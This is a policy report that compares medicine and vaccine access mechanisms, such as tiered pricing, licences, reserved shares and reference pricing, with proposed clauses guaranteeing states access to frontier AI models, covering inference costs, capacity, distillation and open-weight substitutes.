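# Differential pricing and guaranteed shares: medicine and vaccine precedents for AI access clauses

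## What AI access clauses propose and which medicine rules they draw on

An AI access clause is a provision in an international agreement that entitles member states to use specified advanced AI models on stated terms. The terms might cover the price, the amount of use, how soon after a model's release access begins, and what a state must do to keep it. Such clauses are so far mostly ideas in policy papers. Several of the ideas come from medicine, where governments have argued since the 1990s about how poorer countries can get products that a few companies own.

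AI access clauses respond to complaints about dependence on a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China. These companies build the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and everyone else needs their permission to use them. In February 2026, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) warned the G7 governments in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* that a few providers could withdraw access, and asked for "enforceable guarantees for safe and durable access". Four months later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Within days, G7 leaders were discussing access for a limited number of "trusted partners", according to Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for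 cutting-edge US AI models*.

There is also a moral case for access, which applies even if no one is cut off. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, on grounds including human rights and the luck of where a person is born. They leave open how to deliver the benefit.

### What a member state would receive

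"Access" can mean at least three things, and they differ in how much the developer gives up.

With hosted use, the model stays in the developer's data centre. A ministry or company sends requests over the internet and gets answers, either through a chat application or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. The developer keeps the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so it can filter requests, raise the price or close the account. A clause that grants only hosted use gives a state roughly what any paying customer has, plus grounds for a legal complaint if the service ends.

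A dedicated quota would reserve a set amount of a developer's inference capacity (the computing power used to answer requests) for member states, whether as a number of requests, a number of chips or a percentage of the total. Without one, the developer decides whose requests wait when demand exceeds capacity. The best-known model for a percentage quota is the 20% share of vaccine production in Article 12 of the World Health Organization's 2025 Pandemic Agreement, though in November 2026 states were still negotiating the annex that would put it into operation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, mentions a loosely related AI proposal, a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism that Anne Bouverot, the head of France's AI summit, wanted the summit to launch. It would have funded computing infrastructure in developing countries rather than reserving part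 of any model's capacity.

A copy of the weights goes furthest. The state can run the model on its own hardware, adapt it, and keep using it after a quarrel with the developer or the developer's government. Nobody can take the copy back. That is the whole attraction for the recipient, and the whole objection for anyone worried about misuse. (A copy is also worth little to a state without the hardware to run it.)

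Some proposals would share an AI system's results but keep the system itself closed. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single secure international research institution that would share benefits such as medical breakthroughs with all signatories. The paper expects states to join "even if they are not given access to MAGIC's internal research". A country could benefit greatly from a cancer drug developed this way and still be unable to query the model.

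### The main proposals

The plan closest to medicine is the Frontier AI Collaborative, proposed by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). It would be an international public-private partnership modelled partly on two health funds: Gavi, which finances vaccines for lower-income countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes, buy or build AI systems, and pass them on to societies that the market serves badly. Ho and colleagues suggest that the market might serve these societies badly because commercial systems may not suit local languages and values, and because companies may set prices that shut people out or, fearing imitation, restrict how deeply outsiders can work with a model. To address the price problem, the Collaborative would "price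 access to AI models in a way that is equitable".

The Collaborative would get its models by "contracting access" from developers, so the low price it offers users would depend on the price it negotiates and on donors covering any gap. Developers could refuse to sell. Ho and colleagues themselves warn that general-purpose models can do harm as well as good, so distributing them widely may spread dangerous capabilities. They also note that the obstacles facing underserved populations "run much deeper than access alone" and include schooling, infrastructure and a shortage of local firms able to build on the technology.

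Ho and colleagues designed an institution, whereas the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has set out a range of options. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing development resources (chips, data, expertise), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Access could come through applications, APIs or open-source models. In a summary under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest "region-based pricing to make their systems more affordable in lower-income countries", and export financing from the governments of frontier states. Region-based pricing is tiered pricing, and it is optional here, since they say only that companies "could" do it.

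One objection on GovAI's list is that benefit sharing may be redundant, since a treaty is unnecessary if the market already provides access. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, API prices are falling fast, and companies want new customers. The events of June 2026 partly answer this objection, because they showed that one government could suspend commercial access by letter. But the objection still applies to older and cheaper models, and an access clause that covered only those would grant very little. GovAI also lists the risk of coercion. A state that comes to rely on shared access gives the provider leverage over it, which a frontier government may regard as an advantage.

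In December 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025). The framework defines benefit sharing as "fair distribution of and access to AI's opportunities and gains under conditions of safety" and has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Technology transfer and non-proliferation conflict, most obviously over model weights, and any access clause would have to specify which models to share and which to withhold.

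Haydn Belfield's allied partnership has a much narrower membership. Belfield imagines the United States, its allies (Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia) and the leading Western companies building frontier models together in clusters on American soil. The template is the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts partner countries into tiers according to what they paid. These tiers determine, among other things, each country's place in the queue. Under that programme, "allies have limited access while the US Government has first access", and Belfield expects something similar for AI. Allies would negotiate their terms before joining and could leave if they disliked the results. The buyer's money and resources would therefore determine its entitlement, which is close to the reverse of what Gavi does.

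All of these are policy designs without wording that a diplomat could mark up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the exception among the main proposals, with numbered articles, definitions and thresholds. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that regards superhuman AI built with present methods as a threat to human survival. The draft mainly aims to halt frontier development by prohibiting training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, slightly below the amount used for models near the frontier in August 2025. It also addresses access, since existing models would keep running and the preamble describes the parties as "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems".

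The articles mainly give a member access to chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Article I allows only parties to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, a sale of AI chips between parties "has a presumption of approval", while a sale to an outsider has a presumption of denial. A member can therefore buy hardware and run existing models on it, if it can get the models. Article VI also lets an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, cap the world's annual output of AI chips, but it contains no rule for dividing the capped supply.

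The draft does require a state to hand over a newly trained model in one situation. Under Article IV, the treaty's technical body can ask for a copy, for inspection, from any training run large enough to need monitoring. In a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article XIII, on model testing, provides that "Parties will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. So the fullest treaty text available protects a member's ability to keep using AI but creates no right to anyone else's model at any price.

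### What medicine has to lend

The borrowing from medicine is uneven. MIRI's draft and Belfield's partnership take their forms from arms control, nuclear energy and defence procurement. The health precedents turn up in Ho and colleagues' Collaborative and in the Oxford work. Ten days after the framework, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) cited patent pooling and differentiated licensing of medicines as models for opening up AI, proprietary models included. More recently, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) named the technology-transfer provisions of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as a precedent for moving computing power, algorithms and data across borders. (Those provisions are weaker than they sound. They oblige rich countries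 to offer their companies incentives to transfer technology to the poorest ones, and oblige no company to transfer any.)

Some people who know the record of benefit sharing in global health do not want to copy it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) wrote in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that it "tends to fall short of advancing equity", citing countries that supply genetic material for research and then don't get the resulting pandemic products. Both joined in the Oxford framework months later.

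Patents help explain why the health rules exist. A new medicine is expensive to develop but often cheap to make. A patent lets its holder stop others from making or selling the product so that the holder can recover the cost of development. Under TRIPS, this protection must last at least 20 years from the filing date. Without competitors, the holder can charge the most profitable price, which can be far above the cost of production.

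Suppose a year's treatment costs $50 to make. One million patients in rich countries would pay $5,000 for it, and ten million patients in poor countries could pay $100. If the company must set one price for the world, it would earn $4.95 billion above production cost by charging $5,000. At $100, it would reach all eleven million patients but earn only $550 million. The company would therefore charge $5,000, and the ten million patients in poor countries would go without the treatment, even though they could pay twice its production cost.

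Three institutions recur in the attempts to fix this. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers trade agreements among governments. Its TRIPS agreement, in force since 1995, requires most members to grant patents on medicines, which many countries, including India, had previously declined to do. Exceptions known as "TRIPS flexibilities" let governments limit patent rights, for example to protect public health. The WTO does not buy medicines or set their prices. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, assesses the quality of medicines and vaccines, coordinates the response to emergencies, and hosts negotiations between states on health agreements. Gavi is an alliance of governments, companies, foundations and UN agencies. Ho and colleagues describe it as funding innovation and negotiating bulk contracts with pharmaceutical companies for vaccination in low-income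 countries.

Between them, these bodies and their member governments have tried or designed the following mechanisms:

- Tiered pricing: a company charges poorer countries less for the same product.
- Compulsory licences: a government allows someone to make or import a patented product without the patent holder's consent.
- Voluntary licences: the patent holder gives that permission itself, usually for a listed set of countries.
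- Joint purchase: countries buy together, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines through COVAX, the scheme that Gavi administered from 2020 to 2023.
- Reserved shares: a producer must offer a fixed percentage of its output to an international body, free or at an affordable price.
- Allocation formulas: a rule divides a limited supply among countries, for instance by population or by medical need.
- Export rules: states limit one another's freedom to keep a product at home in an emergency.

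### Four questions for every mechanism

Four questions apply to every mechanism on the list: whether it lowers the price, secures a quantity, delivers on time, and binds the producer. Each needs a separate answer because a rule can do well on one and fail completely on another.

A low price does not help a country if supply runs out before its order is filled. For AI, the price is what a user pays per request or per unit of text, and the supply is the inference capacity available to process requests. A clause could promise a 90% discount and still leave a health ministry waiting behind customers who pay full price.

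Delays matter for vaccines because epidemics peak and pass, and for AI because models become outdated. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already "both outdated and widely available". At that pace, an access clause that took a year to deliver would give its beneficiaries little they couldn't get without it.

Binding the producer is difficult because states sign treaties, but companies own the patents, factories and model weights. An agreement between governments binds a company only through a national law that compels it or a contract it chose to sign. If the company can refuse the contract, or its home government can forbid delivery, the clause cannot guarantee the price, quantity or date it sets.

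## How access to an AI model differs from a dose or a patent

The medicine rules cover physical products, such as pills and vaccine doses, and the patents on them. Hosted access to an AI model, by contrast, is a service that the developer performs for each request, on machines it owns or rents. This difference changes most of the properties that determine whether an access rule works.

| | Pill | Vaccine dose | Hosted AI model |
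|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more unit | Usually low once a factory is running | Low to moderate, plus refrigeration | Chip time and electricity for every request |
| Limit on capacity | Eases as other factories start production | Severe early in a pandemic | The chips running at that hour; nobody can stockpile answers |
| Resale | Easy, since boxes cross borders | Harder, since doses must stay cold | Possible through shared or resold accounts, which the supplier can close |
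| Copying | Feasible for a competent chemist, unless a patent forbids it | Hard without the maker's know-how | Almost free for whoever holds the weights; partial for everyone else |
| Time until superseded | Often decades | Decades for some vaccines, a year for influenza | Months |
| Withdrawal after delivery | No | No | Yes, at any moment |

### Why every answer uses chips and power

A trained model is a file of numbers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the file. At one byte per number, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, so another copy costs almost nothing.

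Running the model is what costs money. Engineers call this inference, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into numbers.
2. The chips hold the weights in fast memory, because fetching them from a disk for each request would take far too long. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 at one byte per weight would fill 35 of them before anyone had asked a question.
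3. The chips multiply the input numbers by the weights, layer after layer, and arrive at a probability for every token that could come next.
4. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the chips repeat the calculation for the next. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 1,000 rounds.

Many models reduce computation by using only some of their weights for each token, but an answer still requires a lot of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 235 billion weights, of which 22 billion are active at a time. Each active weight needs about two operations per token (one multiplication and one addition), so the model performs about 44 billion operations per token, or 44 trillion for the 1,000-token answer. These operations use electricity and produce heat that the data centre has to remove.

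A chip can serve many users at once, which spreads the cost, but each conversation takes up its own memory, which limits how many fit. Past that limit, the next user waits or gets an error message. Someone using a model needs the data centre for every sentence, whereas a patient who has a pill no longer needs the factory that made it.

The same calculation applies to a state that receives weights. Kimi K3 needs 35 processors, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require any group of more than 16 to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

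### Prices and queues

Developers charge by the token. In late 2026 the two leading American companies both charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for their top general models, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Output costs more partly because chips can process the whole input together but must produce the answer one token at a time. Both companies had charged $10 and $50 for the preceding model. For Anthropic, that was already a reduction, because it had launched Claude Fable 5 at less than half the price of its earlier Mythos Preview.

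Suppose a health ministry wants summaries of a million patient records, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. Under the formula that OpenAI publishes, the input would cost $16,000 and the output $20,000, or $36,000 in all. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol would do the job for $9,000, perhaps less well. (Long reasoning before an answer also counts as output, so harder work could cost far more.)

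The price also depends on how quickly the work is done and where. OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background work that can wait eight hours, which would bring the ministry's bill down to $21,600. For its fastest service it charges three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. OpenAI adds 10% to keep processing in a particular region, and Anthropic adds 10% to keep it in the United States. A clause that fixed a price per token would therefore also have to specify the speed and location of processing.

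Developers sell speed because they do not have enough chips to serve everyone at once. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that they often have to buy capacity before they know what demand will be. At the time, Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. By October Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from the big cloud companies, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) found in the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic had spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on expensive short-term computing. Some of its capacity comes from SpaceX under agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A developer that promised capacity to a treaty body might not control that capacity.

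In a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, against 37% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini, according to the technology analyst Nick Patience. The survey counted the allowances in customers' own subscriptions as limits, so part of the 62% may reflect cheap plans rather than a shortage of chips. Most of the other evidence concerns Anthropic alone. Still, even the lowest figure, Gemini's, is nearly a third of paying business customers.

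An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that a developer short of capacity can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer computing elsewhere. Member states with discounted access would be obvious candidates for usage limits and delays.

Neither company's price list shows what a request costs to serve. The cost of an access rule, though, depends heavily on whether the developer's chips are busy. An extra request costs little more than the electricity if a chip is idle, but if the chip is full, the request displaces a paying customer, so a 90% discount costs the developer 90% of the list price. A pill maker with spare factory capacity is better placed than a developer with full chips, because it can supply poor patients without turning away rich ones, provided that the cheap pills are not resold in rich markets.

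Idle computing capacity is the cheapest thing a developer could give away, and the developer cannot store it for later. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic tightened limits on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time. In Nairobi that is 3 p.m. to 9 p.m., which leaves most of the working day free. A clause that reserved off-peak capacity might cost the developer little and still suit a ministry with records to summarise, but it would not suit a hospital that needs answers at 4 p.m.

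### Copying and distillation

A patent holder has to publish a description of the invention that a skilled person could follow. After that, only the law prevents a rival from making the product, and a government can change the law. AI developers protect their weights by keeping them secret, so legal permission to copy them doesn't help anyone who doesn't have the file.

Distillation partly gets round the secrecy. A developer puts questions to a strong model and trains another model, usually a smaller one, on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. At a guess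 of 2,000 tokens per answer, that many answers would cost $400 at the late-2026 price of OpenAI's best model. Distillation can transfer selected skills very cheaply, but it can't reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips.

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, they objected that it lets Chinese developers keep closing the gap without paying for the research, computing and electricity that a frontier model requires. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese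 government awareness", as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July the ministry had gone further and denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* records.

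The two governments disagree more about whether a supplier may forbid distillation than about the technique itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems. How much distillation has narrowed the gap is also disputed. AsiaOne quotes a US official who considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

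Even the smaller estimate gives a supplier reason to be wary of an access clause. Someone collecting answers for distillation can look much like an ordinary heavy user, and a discount makes the collecting cheaper. Resale makes users harder to identify. The agencies described a grey market in resold access that already gets around geographic restrictions, so buyers elsewhere might obtain a low price meant for one country. A developer would probably want each member government to enforce its terms of use against local companies, which is a lot to ask of a government that regards distillation as normal.

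The agencies suggested that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. This would worry recipients because, as The Next Web pointed out, every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. A regulator can test a batch of vaccine on arrival, but a ministry would find it much harder to show that its model had become slightly worse than the one its treaty promised.

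### Keeping a dose and losing a model

A government that has received a vaccine dose can use it until it expires, even if the manufacturer goes bankrupt or its home country bans exports. Hosted access to an AI model is useful only while it continues, and it can stop without notice, as users of Claude Fable 5 found in June 2026.

Access can also shrink while the account stays open. Anthropic automatically sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models to guard against misuse. A public health agency's entitlement might therefore exclude the subject it cares about most, unless the agency qualifies for the company's verification programme. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a customer's needs) to new users, and existing users can run their adapted versions only until OpenAI retires the underlying model. It is already retiring GPT-4.1,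 which it released in April 2025.

On the other hand, a developer that keeps this control may agree to hosted access where it would refuse to hand over the weights.

Models also lose their value sooner. The yellow fever vaccine in use today comes from a strain developed in the 1930s, and one dose usually protects for life. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and five successors by the following April, according to Epoch AI's list of release dates. GPT-5 still worked, and a ministry summarising records might be happy with it for years. But it had lost its lead, which matters most where users compete, as software companies do, or where an attacker may have the newer model. Seasonal influenza vaccine is the closest medical comparison, since manufacturers reformulate it every year, but a dose that arrives on time protects its recipient for the season even if others have a newer one.

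### Open-weight models as substitutes

A model loses some of its lead because competitors release the weights of their own models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The average was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Other measurements give a longer delay. Epoch AI put the delay in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public, but eight to ten where they were private. Developers can train on public questions,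 deliberately or by accident, so the private figure probably better predicts how a model will do on unfamiliar work. A right to frontier access would then give its holder a lead of roughly four to ten months.

Followers have kept up partly because catching up gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cited estimates in 2023 that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Small users also benefit. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers (Patience, 2026, *Edition 15*). That might be enough for an office, but a national health service would need a data centre.

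Like a dose, an open model has the advantage that nobody can take it back once it has been downloaded, but it doesn't bring the same price drop as a generic medicine. Generic pills commonly sell for a small fraction of the original price because the patent accounted for most of that price. An open model's licence may be free, but someone still has to pay for the chips to run it. In July 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz estimated that the median open-weight model near the frontier cost only about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then seven months old. This is only one estimate, and the cheapest open models may cost far less. Patience argues that open models also limit what closed developers can charge, even without winning many customers, so people who never use an open model may save money too.

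No rule requires a company to release its next model. Three days before Meta's open release, the company had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and did not release its weights.

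## Charging poorer countries lower prices

The company in the earlier example, whose treatment costs $50 to make, earned $4.95 billion by charging $5,000 everywhere, which left out ten million patients who could pay $100. With tiered pricing, it could charge $5,000 in rich countries and $100 in poor ones. It would then earn $5.45 billion, and all eleven million patients would get the treatment. Drug companies and health charities have both supported tiered pricing at times because, in theory, poor patients gain and nobody else pays more.

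### How much each country should pay

The standard economic case comes from Danzon and Towse (2003), in *Differential Pricing for Pharmaceuticals*. They start from the fact that research is a joint cost. Once a company has developed a drug for rich countries, a patient in Malawi adds only the cost of making and delivering the pills. Somebody still has to pay for the research, and no accounting rule can identify Malawi's part of it. So the useful question is which set of prices would raise the money while driving away the fewest buyers. The answer is a formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey's work in 1927:

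(p − c)/p = k/e

Here p is the price in one country and c is the cost of supplying one more unit. Price sensitivity, e, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The constant k is the same for every country and depends on how much revenue the company needs. The left-hand side is the fraction of the price left after paying for production.

Suppose c is $10 and k is 0.8. In a country where e is 1, the fraction is 0.8 and the price is $50, of which $40 goes towards research. In a country where e is 4, the fraction is 0.2 and the price is $12.50, of which $2.50 goes towards research. A higher price in the second country would exclude many buyers, so it would raise little money.

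Danzon and Towse think buyers who pay $50 would be wrong to suspect that they are subsidising those who pay $12.50, because rich countries would otherwise have to find the $2.50 themselves. If the company had to raise the same sum by charging everyone one price, and rich countries supplied most of it, that price would have to be slightly above $50, and the poor market would almost disappear. One simulation they cite found that replacing a single world price with a separate price for each country would give four to seven times as many people access.

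A profit-maximising monopolist follows the same formula with k equal to 1, so it sets the right pattern of prices, though the level may be too high. Danzon and Towse expect rival drugs to bring the level down over time, but this is less likely for a drug that has no rival.

### Keeping the prices apart

The formula treats each country as a separate market. This works only if units sold at a low price stay in the country where the company sold them, and rich buyers cannot use that price to demand the same.

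In 2002, HIV medicines that GlaxoSmithKline had supplied cheaply for patients in West Africa were resold to wholesalers in Europe. The next year, the European Union adopted a regulation that barred the reimport of registered low-price medicines from 76 countries. To qualify, a company had to sell at 75% below the average price in rich countries, or at production cost plus 15%. The packs carried a special logo, and the products were supposed to differ in colour, size or shape so that customs officers could spot them.

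The second problem is reference pricing, in which a government uses foreign prices to decide what it will pay at home. Customs officers can't stop it. Danzon and Towse say this is equivalent to importing the foreign price, and they think companies' fear of it is probably the biggest single obstacle to low prices in poor countries. A company that expects Canada to copy Kenya's price will charge Kenya more, or not sell there.

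Their remedy is to keep the discount secret. The company sells to wholesalers everywhere at one price and later pays poor countries a confidential rebate. Wholesalers have no cheap stock to smuggle, and foreign governments see no low price to copy. But citizens can't see whether their government got a good deal, so Danzon and Towse suggest an independent auditor. This remedy would be hard to use in an AI access clause because treaties are normally public, and customers paying full price could see that members had been promised, say, 75% off.

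### Very unequal countries

Even perfectly separate markets might not help the poor. In *An Economic Justification for Open Access to Essential Medicine Patents*, Flynn, Hollis and Palmedo (2009) replied to Danzon and Towse that a company looks at who within a country can pay, and that in a very unequal country this may be a small group of rich people.

One model of the market for HIV medicines in South Africa, where the richest tenth of the population earned 58% of all income, assumes that infection is equally common at every income, patients will spend up to 5% of their income on treatment, and production costs almost nothing. At $1,481 a year, only the richest tenth of the 5.5 million patients would buy the medicine, and the company would take in $815 million. A price of $396 would double the number of buyers but cut revenue to $436 million. A price of $18 would reach everyone but bring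 in only $99 million. The company would therefore charge $1,481, leaving nine in ten patients without the medicine.

In Norway, where incomes are much more equal, the same method gives a most profitable price of $1,468, which 80% of patients could afford. So a company free to set the most profitable price in each country would charge slightly more in South Africa than in Norway.

The figures also show that the patent is a poor bargain for South Africa. The excluded South Africans would together have paid up to $575 million, or 71 cents for every dollar the company earned, compared with 18 cents in Norway.

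The model's weak point is its assumption that every patient pays alone. A health ministry that buys for public clinics has no reason to accept a price aimed at the richest tenth, and Danzon and Towse recommend this kind of buyer, with a separate low price for the poor. Flynn and colleagues answer that many working people earn too much to use public clinics and too little to pay the private price. Some evidence supports Flynn and colleagues. *A win-win solution?* (Moon, Jambert and colleagues, 2011) reports that a 2002 study of 13 countries found higher medicine prices where inequality was higher and no significant effect of average income.

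### What companies charged

Moon and colleagues, some of whom worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, collected a decade of prices. For HIV medicines, they could compare companies' tier prices with the prices of generics, which other manufacturers make where patents or licences permit. One review of more than 7,000 purchases by developing countries from 2002 to 2007 found that the tier price was 23% to 498% above the generic price for 15 of 18 drugs. In a later comparison of published prices, the generic was cheaper for 27 of 30 products.

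Competition from a generic pushed down Abbott's tier price for Kaletra, an HIV medicine. In 2002 Abbott offered the drug to African and other very poor countries for $500 a year, and the price stayed there for seven years. In August 2009 a generic became available at $470, and several weeks later Abbott cut its price to $440.

Countries outside the lowest price tier paid much more. Honduras paid $7,775 for Kaletra in 2006, about six times what Brazil paid, although income per head in Honduras was a quarter of Brazil's. Brazil had a bigger market and could credibly threaten to override the patent. Abbott then created a middle tier of $2,200 for 40 countries, and cut the price to $1,000 after Thailand overrode the patent in January 2007.

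Malaria drug prices followed a similar course. Novartis supplied a treatment for $2.40, described as its cost price, and kept it there for five years. A generic competitor brought the price to $1.80, and a cheaper substitute brought it to $1.50. Either Novartis's costs fell just as competitors arrived, or the "cost price" had included a margin that nobody outside the company could check.

Larger discounts can still leave prices well above what generic makers could charge. *Profits First, Health Second* reports that Gilead charged $84,000 per course for its hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in the United States and $900 in Egypt, India and Pakistan, a 99% discount. Generic makers could have sold the drug at a profit for $150 to $300.

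Tiered pricing did better where few patients needed a drug. Eli Lilly's prices for two drug-resistant tuberculosis medicines stayed below those of generic makers, because the market was too small for competitors to produce cheaply. But the price of one, capreomycin, rose from about $1 to $4 a vial over the decade. Even that price depended on Lilly's willingness to keep supplying the drug, and when Lilly stopped making it for this market, the next supplier charged $8.

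Many drugs had no meaningful price tiers. In 2011, prices of widely used cancer medicines hardly varied across Southeast Asia, although average incomes differed at least threefold, according to *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*.

Vaccines have had steeper tiers, partly because large agencies buy them. Moon and colleagues give these prices for a pneumococcal vaccine from GlaxoSmithKline, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia:

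| Buyer, around 2010 | Price per dose |
|---|---|
| Gavi, for up to 72 developing countries | $7 for about a fifth of the doses, then $3.50 |
| Brazil, under an eight-year contract | $16, falling to $7 |
| Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), for Latin America | $14.85 |
| European buyers | $49 to $56 |

The order roughly matches income. Gavi's price was still above the estimated production cost of $1 to $3, and the middle-income buyers paid at least twice as much as Gavi. A clause in PAHO's contracts entitles it to the supplier's lowest price anywhere, so GlaxoSmithKline had a reason to keep the Latin American market separate. It sold two-dose vials to Gavi and single-dose vials to PAHO.

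Poorer countries can also end up paying more than richer ones. In January 2021 South Africa agreed to pay $5.25 a dose for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, made by the Serum Institute of India, while the EU was paying about $2.15. The EU's price was known only because a Belgian minister had posted it online. South African officials said they had been told that richer countries got a discount for having invested in the research. By that logic, a country pays less because it could afford to pay early. Belfield's proposed AI partnership similarly uses contributions to determine each ally's place in the queue.

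### American prices tied to foreign ones

Since 2025 the US government has been trying to abolish the higher price tier in which Americans pay more than everyone else. On 12 May 2025 President Trump ordered health officials to obtain "most favoured nation" prices, meaning prices in line with what comparable countries pay. The order led to three reference-pricing programmes, described in *The Most Favored Nation Policy* (Gurung, 2026). The first, GENEROUS, began in January 2026 and ties prices in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to those in eight countries, according to *Potential Impact of U.S MFN Pricing on Ex-US Product Launch*.

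GLOBE goes further because drug makers can't opt out. It covers certain drugs in Medicare Part B, the branch of public insurance for older people that pays for outpatient care, including some medicines that doctors administer. If the American price exceeds an international benchmark, the manufacturer pays Medicare the difference as a rebate. The programme starts on 1 January 2027 in areas containing 25% of beneficiaries (Grossi, *CMS Finalizes Mandatory GLOBE Model to Test Lower Part B Drug Costs*, 2026). The industry's trade association sued in October 2026, arguing that Congress had never authorised such price-setting (Grossi, *PhRMA Sues to Block CMS Most Favored Nation Model for Part B*, 2026).

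GLOBE's benchmark draws on 19 countries, none of them poor. FDA Law Blog's *MFN Drug Pricing Update* (2026) explains that the proposed list included only OECD members (mostly rich countries) whose income per head was at least 60% of the American level. A company can therefore give Kenya a low price without directly lowering its American one. Prices in poorer countries could still affect the American price indirectly, because some of the 19 countries look at prices in poorer neighbours when setting their own.

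The reference countries face a bigger risk, which is that companies won't launch new medicines there. In *Tracking MFN's impact on innovative medicine launches*, Staples, Toneva and colleagues (2026) calculate that the United States supplies 68% of a new medicine's revenue in its first five years, against 16% for the five largest European markets together. On those figures, and ignoring production costs, a company would earn more by skipping all five if launching there reduced its American revenue by more than about 24%. GLOBE alone could hardly reduce it that much, because it covers only some drugs and a quarter of beneficiaries, but a broader policy might. According to El Español's *La política de precios de Trump* (2026), a modelling study in *The Lancet* found that matching prices would put three in four innovative medicines at risk of not reaching the European market.

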